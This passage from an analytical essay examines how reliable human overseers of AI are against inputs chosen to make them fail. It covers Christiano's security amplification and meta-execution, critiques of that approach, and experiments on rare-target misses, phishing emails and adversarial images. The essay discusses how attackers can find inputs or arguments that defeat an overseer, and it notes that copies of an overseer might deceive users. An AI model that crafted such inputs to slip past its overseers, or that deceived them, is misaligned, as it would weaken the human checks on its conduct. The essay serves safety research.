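If an intruder can falsify the level reading whenever a leak occurs, P(context) in the illustration rises from 0.0015 to 1, and the probability of the error rises from 0.00075 to 0.5. The frequency now depends on whether there is an intruder, what the intruder knows about the crew, and how easily the intruder can reach the instruments, and no longer on the valve's history.

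The contexts an intruder creates can also depend on the defence. If a plant replaces a gauge that misleads operators through an ordinary fault, that context becomes rarer and the others stay about as common, so the total risk falls. But an intruder who can no longer falsify the gauge may disable an alarm instead. A risk assessment that assumed the intruder had only one method would then show a large improvement where there was little or none.

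Simulator training shows a mild form of the same problem. According to the NRC, trainers have observed that operators can be "made to fail" with particular combinations of plant conditions and mindset. Trainers also know how to build such scenarios for their own crews. If a trainer defeats nine crews out of ten, plant managers should want to know. But that 0.9 failure rate is not the crews' HEP in an accident, which would not have predicted the trainer's success.

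In 2007, the NRC issued a user's guide with a newer approach to estimating human error probabilities. Dawson explains that this approach relies on a consensus of experts. Experts can make a decent estimate of how often a valve sticks, but to estimate how often an unknown opponent will tell a particular lie, they would have to guess what the opponent wants and can do.

ATHEANA's search for bad contexts is still useful against an opponent, perhaps more so than the rest of HRA. The only problem is multiplying by how often a context occurs. An analyst could leave that term out and ask how likely the error is in the worst context an opponent could create, and how much effort creating that context would take.

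### Measuring security by difficulty

Christiano proposed such a measure in 2016, defining the security of an overseer, or of an AI trained to imitate one, as the difficulty of finding an input that causes a breakdown. If bad inputs are hard enough to find, nobody will meet one in practice, however many exist. The two combination locks show why this differs from counting bad inputs. Both have one right code in ten million, but one is far easier to open.

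Security amplification is the problem of turning an overseer into a system that is harder to attack. Christiano asks for a method that multiplies the difficulty of an attack, because the process is meant to be repeated many times, with a new AI trained after each round. If an attacker initially has to search ten million candidates, doubling the work each round raises that to about ten billion after ten rounds, while adding ten million each round raises it to only 110 million.

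The method requires an overseer that is already fairly secure, because it can do little if random inputs often cause a breakdown. It removes only weaknesses that came from the person, so any that the AI acquires in training need a separate remedy.

Christiano's candidate was meta-execution, in which no copy of the overseer sees a whole input. Each copy handles a small part and answers questions about it from other copies, which combine the answers without seeing the part themselves.

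Christiano illustrates this with an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy of the agent holds the word "not", another holds "playing" and a third holds "solitaire". Other copies work out that the sentence says somebody is not doing something, and ask what the activity is only if they need to know. The system might understand the sentence without any single copy having read it.

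An attacker must then find a message that leads the copies to write the phrase themselves. The copies can make this difficult by varying their wording at random, even without knowing which phrase to avoid. This matters because a defence that had to identify each weakness in advance would fail against a cleverer attacker. Random variation does not protect an agent that fails on a common phrase such as "one more", because the copies would soon write it by accident.

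A misleading argument is a more realistic threat than a magic phrase. Splitting the argument into words does not help, because somebody still has to judge whether it is sound. Christiano suggests dividing that judgement too. One copy decides whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and another reviews the record of such decisions and judges whether it should have been convincing. If a single step is deceptive, the copies can divide it further.

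An attacker might still construct an argument that convinces the overseer, and whose record also looks convincing, and so on at every level. No amount of amplification would stop such an argument. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example and was unsure whether an argument that passed every check should count as misleading. These doubts are a weak defence, because the same kind of mind judges the argument at every level and could have the same blind spot each time.

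Some judgements are intuitions that nobody can break down. For these, Christiano proposes asking about many random variants of the case and treating the overseer's reaction as one piece of evidence. An overseer's panic at a particular thought experiment would then not determine the judgement by itself.

### The argument from small questions

Christiano later gave a more formal reason for hoping that division helps. Imagine that a well-meaning person picks questions at random by every method they can think of, and let µ(*Q*) be the probability that they pick question *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is −log µ(*Q*). With a base-2 logarithm, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the question is half as likely. A question picked once in ten million times has a complexity of about 23 bits.

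Selection can be measured on the same scale. If a source makes some questions up to *k* times as likely as random picking would, it applies log₂ *k* bits of selection pressure, where *k* is the factor from the earlier limit on failure rates. Ten bits correspond to a factor of 1,024, so with an average failure rate of 0.001, an attacker who applies about ten bits raises the limit to 1, where it no longer gives any protection.

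The argument then has three main steps:

- The simplest question that can cause a breakdown has some minimum complexity.
- A group can split any complex question into simpler ones, until it reaches basic questions that it cannot divide further.
- If the basic questions are all simpler than the simplest attack, no member of the group ever sees an attack.

A subquestion may be simpler than its parent because several questions can lead to it. For example, "When did this event happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano assumes that half of the random picks are made by choosing some other question and then one of its *N* subquestions. The probability of a subquestion is therefore at least the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it, divided by 2*N*. With 16 subquestions per question, 2*N*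 is 32, which corresponds to 5 bits. So a subquestion is simpler than its parent if it leaves out more than about 5 bits of information about which question it came from.

Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity was not the right one and expected somebody to improve on it. The argument also depends on the group behaving well whenever its members do, and Christiano's example of the user's wishes showed that this is not guaranteed.

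Researchers can partly test whether basic questions are safe. Christiano calculates that one person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce two million. Even slight selection should make these questions much more dangerous than random ones, so a dedicated team could do the equivalent of searching 100 million (10^8) random questions. Christiano would be surprised if this search found an attack on a careful overseer, and would feel fairly safe relying on 10^8 random questions to contain none. Christiano would feel quite unsafe at 10^30, and could not say where between the two numbers attacks would start to appear. By the rule of three, even if a test of 10^8 random questions found no bad ones, it would show only that fewer than about 3 in 100 million are bad.

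### Whether small questions are enough

Small questions may be safe but useless. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of these proposals, gave the example of a bilingual person who can translate a sentence but can't explain every choice in steps that others could follow. If no copy may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary.

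Christiano accepts this loss, which leaves an impoverished overseer who can answer only, say, the billion most common questions. The hope, called universality, is that enough copies of this overseer could still work out anything, given time and outside information. If so, a table of a billion answers would be enough to support reasoning of any difficulty.

Such a table would make the list of permitted inputs finite, so testers could in principle check every one, and how often each arrives would no longer matter. Checking a billion questions at 30 seconds each would take about 5,000 person-years, which is a huge effort but possible. Nobody has shown that a list of this size is enough. There is some reason to doubt it, because Ought's participants disagreed about single steps of an argument when they could not see the rest.

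### Objections to security amplification

Dai had hoped that controlling AI would not require withstanding hostile inputs, because ordinary computer security offers only two methods. Engineers can prove that a system is secure, or they can find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A proof needs an exact definition of a security failure, which nobody has for human judgement. Finding the weaknesses first does not work against an attacker even slightly cleverer than the defenders.

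Christiano replied that the system need only resist attackers no smarter than the best AI that could be built with the available computing power. Christiano thought the only serious candidate for achieving this was adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause failures and the AI learns from them. Dai answered that another AI built with the same computing power might have different abilities and find kinds of weaknesses the red team had missed.

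Dai also objects that somebody has to tell the red team which responses count as catastrophic, and that person is bound to miss some catastrophic failures because they cannot recognise them. This objection applies to the measure as well as the remedy. If a search through 100 million questions finds no attack, the overseer may be secure, or the judges may have read a successful attack and approved the answer.

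Other critics doubt the structure itself. One called it a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents and saw no reason why the bureaucracy would behave well. Another pointed out that a faithful copy of a person will lie or withhold an answer whenever that person would think it right. An input that gives a decent overseer a good reason to deceive would then be bad from the user's point of view, even though it contains no trick.

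Christiano has since concluded that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still considers the general approach plausible. When somebody chooses the inputs, the difficulty of finding one that makes the overseer fail is still a better measure than an average error rate, but that difficulty depends on who is searching and how. A more capable AI or a better search method could make a once-safe overseer easy to attack, even if the overseer hasn't changed.

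## Experiments with rare inputs and inputs chosen to cause errors

Psychologists and security researchers have run experiments that change the inputs but keep the people or the task much the same. The simplest change is to make one kind of input rare. A gun in a suitcase looks the same whether guns are rare or common, so if screeners miss more guns when guns are rare, the cause must be how the screeners adapt.

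### Rare targets in visual search

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one. When only 1% of the pictures did, the miss rate was 30%, or 4.3 times as high.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and the other ten could not change their answers.

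| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

When people could not correct their responses, their miss rate was 3.1 times as high when tools were rare. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that many of these misses happened because people pressed a key hastily and noticed the tool a moment too late. When people could correct their responses, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, which was not statistically significant. That is still a 2.5-fold increase, and each of the ten people saw only 20 rare tools, so the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect.

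The people who could not correct their answers had an HEP, counting both misses and false alarms, of about 5.4% when half the pictures contained a tool and 0.7% when 2% did. An analyst who tracked only the HEP would have recorded an eightfold improvement, even though the share of tools these people missed tripled.

In these experiments, the failure probability for a picture with a tool depended on how many other pictures had one, whereas the formula for the HEP as an average over inputs treats the failure probability for each input as fixed. A test where half the questions are deceptive could therefore underestimate how often an overseer fails on deceptive questions in ordinary work, if such questions are rarer there.

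Phone game data cover much rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches by players of Airport Scanner in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The miss rate therefore rose about ninefold, from 8% to 73%. Some of this may be due to unfamiliarity, because players who have hardly ever seen an item may not know what it looks like. Players also lose very little by missing an item.

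### Radiologists at their normal work

An experiment at an American hospital suggests that rarity matters in radiology. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it would matter much there, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray instead of the three seconds or less their volunteers took.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the women whose images the radiologists read had cancer, compared with the usual 0.3%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

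The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the study session, a ratio of 2.5. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed. They raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the session and 20% in normal work, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two conditions differed in setting as well as in the frequency of cancer, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of these two differences. But motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists did worse when they believed the patients were real and waiting for a result.

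This is the experiment on rare inputs most relevant to a careful overseer, because the radiologists had 5 to 30 years of experience, they didn't have to answer within a few seconds, and the stakes seemed high. But they had to get through a batch of images, so they were more hurried than someone with an hour for one question.

### Why people miss rare targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them from other things did not change reliably, but their readiness to answer "present" fell by about 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

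The true shift may be smaller than that. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, possibly because small studies with weak results went unpublished. The shift was greater when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. They learn nearly every time that "absent" was correct, so they become even less willing to answer "present".

An overseer seldom gets such feedback, which might weaken the effect. But a lack of feedback can cause a different error. In some sorting tasks, people who get no feedback start counting more things as targets when targets become rare. An overseer who almost never comes across a manipulative message might therefore start to see manipulation in harmless ones.

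People may also miss rare targets because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This would be worrying for an overseer who has an hour, since a longer task gives the mind more time to wander.

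If misses come from passing lapses, a second look should help. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite evidence for this in a simple task, finding a letter T among Ls. Missing the T once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. But the 2026 conference poster *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes one type of display where people missed a target on both viewings 17.8% of the time, well above the rate expected by chance. For another type, the rate was 4.8%, about what chance predicts. A second copy of the overseer would help mainly with random misses.

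### Attempts to reduce the misses

Telling people to be careful does little to prevent errors. Fleck and Mitroff had warned their volunteers that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped was inserting bursts of pictures in which targets were common and people got feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms.

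Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review several later failures to reduce the effect. Showing searchers the parts of the picture they had not yet looked at made no difference. Filming them improved their overall performance but did not change the gap between rare and common targets. Adding a second reader had mixed results.

Researchers did eliminate the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. This is impractical for baggage screening because it would flag an item in every bag. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target.

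Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with known targets and feedback helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. With the additions, students searched for an average of 2.99 seconds before answering "absent", compared with 2.76 seconds without them.

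Airports add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners. A similar scheme for overseers might plant known bad arguments among ordinary questions. However, in a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for two letters, and how much planting targets helped with each letter depended on how often the planted targets matched it. Planted arguments might therefore help an overseer notice arguments of the same kind but do little for kinds that nobody had thought to plant.

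### Ten emails to the same workforce

Email security tests show how much failure rates can vary between deceptive inputs. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. On one day in each of eight months, the centre sent every employee one of ten simulated phishing emails. An employee failed by clicking on the link. Employees received the emails in a randomly assigned order, so differences between the groups of recipients cannot explain much of the variation in failure rates.

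| Message | Recipients | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,931 | 1.82% |
| 2 | 12,720 | 1.85% |
| 3 | 14,691 | 7.62% |
| 4 | 15,683 | 8.99% |
| 5 | 18,438 | 9.20% |
| 6 | 23,526 | 9.63% |
| 7 | 17,359 | 10.33% |
| 8 | 17,676 | 18.60% |
| 9 | 4,954 | 27.65% |
| 10 | 17,923 | 30.80% |

The highest rate is 17 times the lowest. Messages 3 and 10 had similar themes, yet one drew four times as many clicks per recipient as the other.

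The ten rates average 12.6%. An attacker who had tried all ten messages and then sent only the most effective one would have raised the failure rate to 30.8%, or 2.4 times the average. With ten messages, the largest possible increase is tenfold. An attacker with thousands of candidates could probably find a more effective message.

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. If everybody had been equally likely to click on a given message, about 65% would have clicked by then. The actual share was close to that, so the failures did not come mainly from a careless minority.

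Training made little difference, partly because few people took it seriously. Employees who received training after a failure clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than a control group that received none. By comparison, click rates for the most and least effective messages differed by 29 points. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

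The employees had no imposed time limit and did not know which messages were tests, which are strengths compared with a laboratory task. But reading email was a small part of a busy job, and a click takes a second. An overseer who spends an hour on one message would be much more likely to become suspicious. The rates may also understate how persuasive the messages were, since they include recipients who never opened them.

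### Choices steered by an algorithm

The phishing messages came from a short list, but in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had an algorithm choose inputs in response to a person's behaviour. They trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in a simple task, trained a second algorithm to steer the network's choices, and then tried that algorithm on real people. An opponent who practises on an AI that imitates an overseer would be using the same approach.

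In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two options, hoping for a reward. The algorithm decided when each option would give a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. Participants chose the option it favoured about 70% of the time, which is 1.4 times the 50% expected with no steering. In another task, participants had to press a button when they saw one symbol and not press it when they saw another. The algorithm increased their mistakes by almost a quarter by changing the order of the symbols.

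The 70% is not really a failure rate, because neither option was wrong. Participants also made many quick choices for small rewards and had no reason to spend long on any of them. An overseer with an hour could stop and ask why the rewards were arriving in that pattern, but would have no reason to use the extra time that way without first noticing the pattern.

### Images altered to mislead

An algorithm can adjust the brightness of pixels in a picture of a cat so slightly that people still see a cat, but image-recognition software labels it a dog. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such alterations also affect people. They designed alterations that misled ten neural networks at once, after adding a filter to imitate the blurring in human peripheral vision.

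Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures with the same alteration added upside down. The flipped alteration degrades the picture by about the same amount, but its pattern no longer lines up with the animal.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that the alterations raised errors by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the upside-down version. The alterations also influenced people's answers when neither label was right. Participants who had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog tended to choose the label that the alteration was designed to produce.

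The short exposure is a serious limitation, because Elsayed and colleagues report that the pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. They suggest that people with enough time may be fundamentally harder to fool, perhaps because the brain can re-examine what it first saw, or that they may be just as vulnerable to other kinds of alterations, which an algorithm trained on neural networks would not find.

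Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit. Fifty people sorted cats from dogs and made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the upside-down controls, a ratio of 1.5. The alteration may have caused some of the difference by covering important parts of the animal. The error rate on the controls is also surprisingly high for cats and dogs, so some of the online participants may not have been trying very hard.

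In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants compared two almost identical versions of one picture for as long as they wanted. For example, they chose which version of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. People chose the version the algorithm had altered to look more like the cat or other target about 56% of the time in two of the experiments and about 54% in the third. When the alteration was no more than 2 brightness levels out of 255, people in one of the experiments chose that version 52% of the time, compared with 85% for a neural network that the algorithm had not trained on.

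Forced choices like these can reveal very small influences, but they exaggerate their importance. People who say that one omelette is slightly more cat-like have not mistaken it for a cat, and the participants made relatively few errors when they simply had to name a picture. The results also depend on which options people are given. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) re-examined an earlier finding that people can often guess the label a fooled network has given. One network, for example, had called an orange curve a volcano, but "volcano" is no longer the obvious guess when the alternatives include other orange, glowing things, such as a table lamp. Veerabadran and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the agreement between people and networks is weak and depends on the images and the design of the experiment.

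### How far the ratios apply to an overseer with an hour

The table compares the results. For the two-option tasks without a right answer, the baseline is an even split.

| Comparison | Baseline | Rare or chosen inputs | Ratio | Time for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare targets, 2005 | 7% | 30% | 4.3 | Set by the participant |
| Rare tools, no corrections | 10% | 31% | 3.1 | Usually under 3 seconds |
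| Rare tools, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 2.5 | Usually under 3 seconds |
| Very rare items in a phone game | 8% | 73% | 9 | The pace of the game |
| Rare cancers | 12% | 30% | 2.5 | Normal working pace |
| Most effective email against the average | 12.6% | 30.8% | 2.4 | No limit |
| Most effective email against the least | 1.8% | 30.8% | 17 | No limit |
| Steered choices | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | A quick choice |
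| Altered cats and dogs | 8.9% | 13.5% | 1.5 | No limit |
| Slightly altered picture pairs | 50% | 52% | 1.04 | No limit |

These ratios are a poor way to rank the dangers, because they depend heavily on the baseline. No failure rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio for a task with a baseline of 50% cannot exceed 2, however powerful the algorithm, while a task with a baseline of 1% could have a ratio of 100. The ratio of 17 for the emails depends as much on how harmless the weakest message was as on how effective the strongest was.

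Haste and low stakes probably inflate several of the ratios. Fleck and Mitroff showed that people could correct many of their misses with one extra key press, and an overseer with an hour can reread the whole question. More time helps less against an input that looks right on every reading.

Other features of the experiments make the ratios underestimate the effect of a determined attack. The emails were ten ready-made candidates, the image algorithm never learned from human responses, and the radiologists faced no opponent. An attacker who could adjust each message to a particular overseer's reactions would have a large advantage over anything the participants faced.

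The ratios from these experiments all concern ordinary errors, or preferences between equally good options, rather than breakdowns in careful, unhurried people. The radiologist who missed a tumour was still looking for tumours, the employee who clicked on a link had not turned against the hospital, and even the steered participants were trying to win rewards. Multiplying a guessed breakdown rate by one of these ratios would therefore be unjustified.

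Larger versions of the same studies would not fill this gap. The medical centre delivered about 148,000 test emails, but these tested some 20,000 people on only ten different inputs. A search for one rare bad input may have to try millions.
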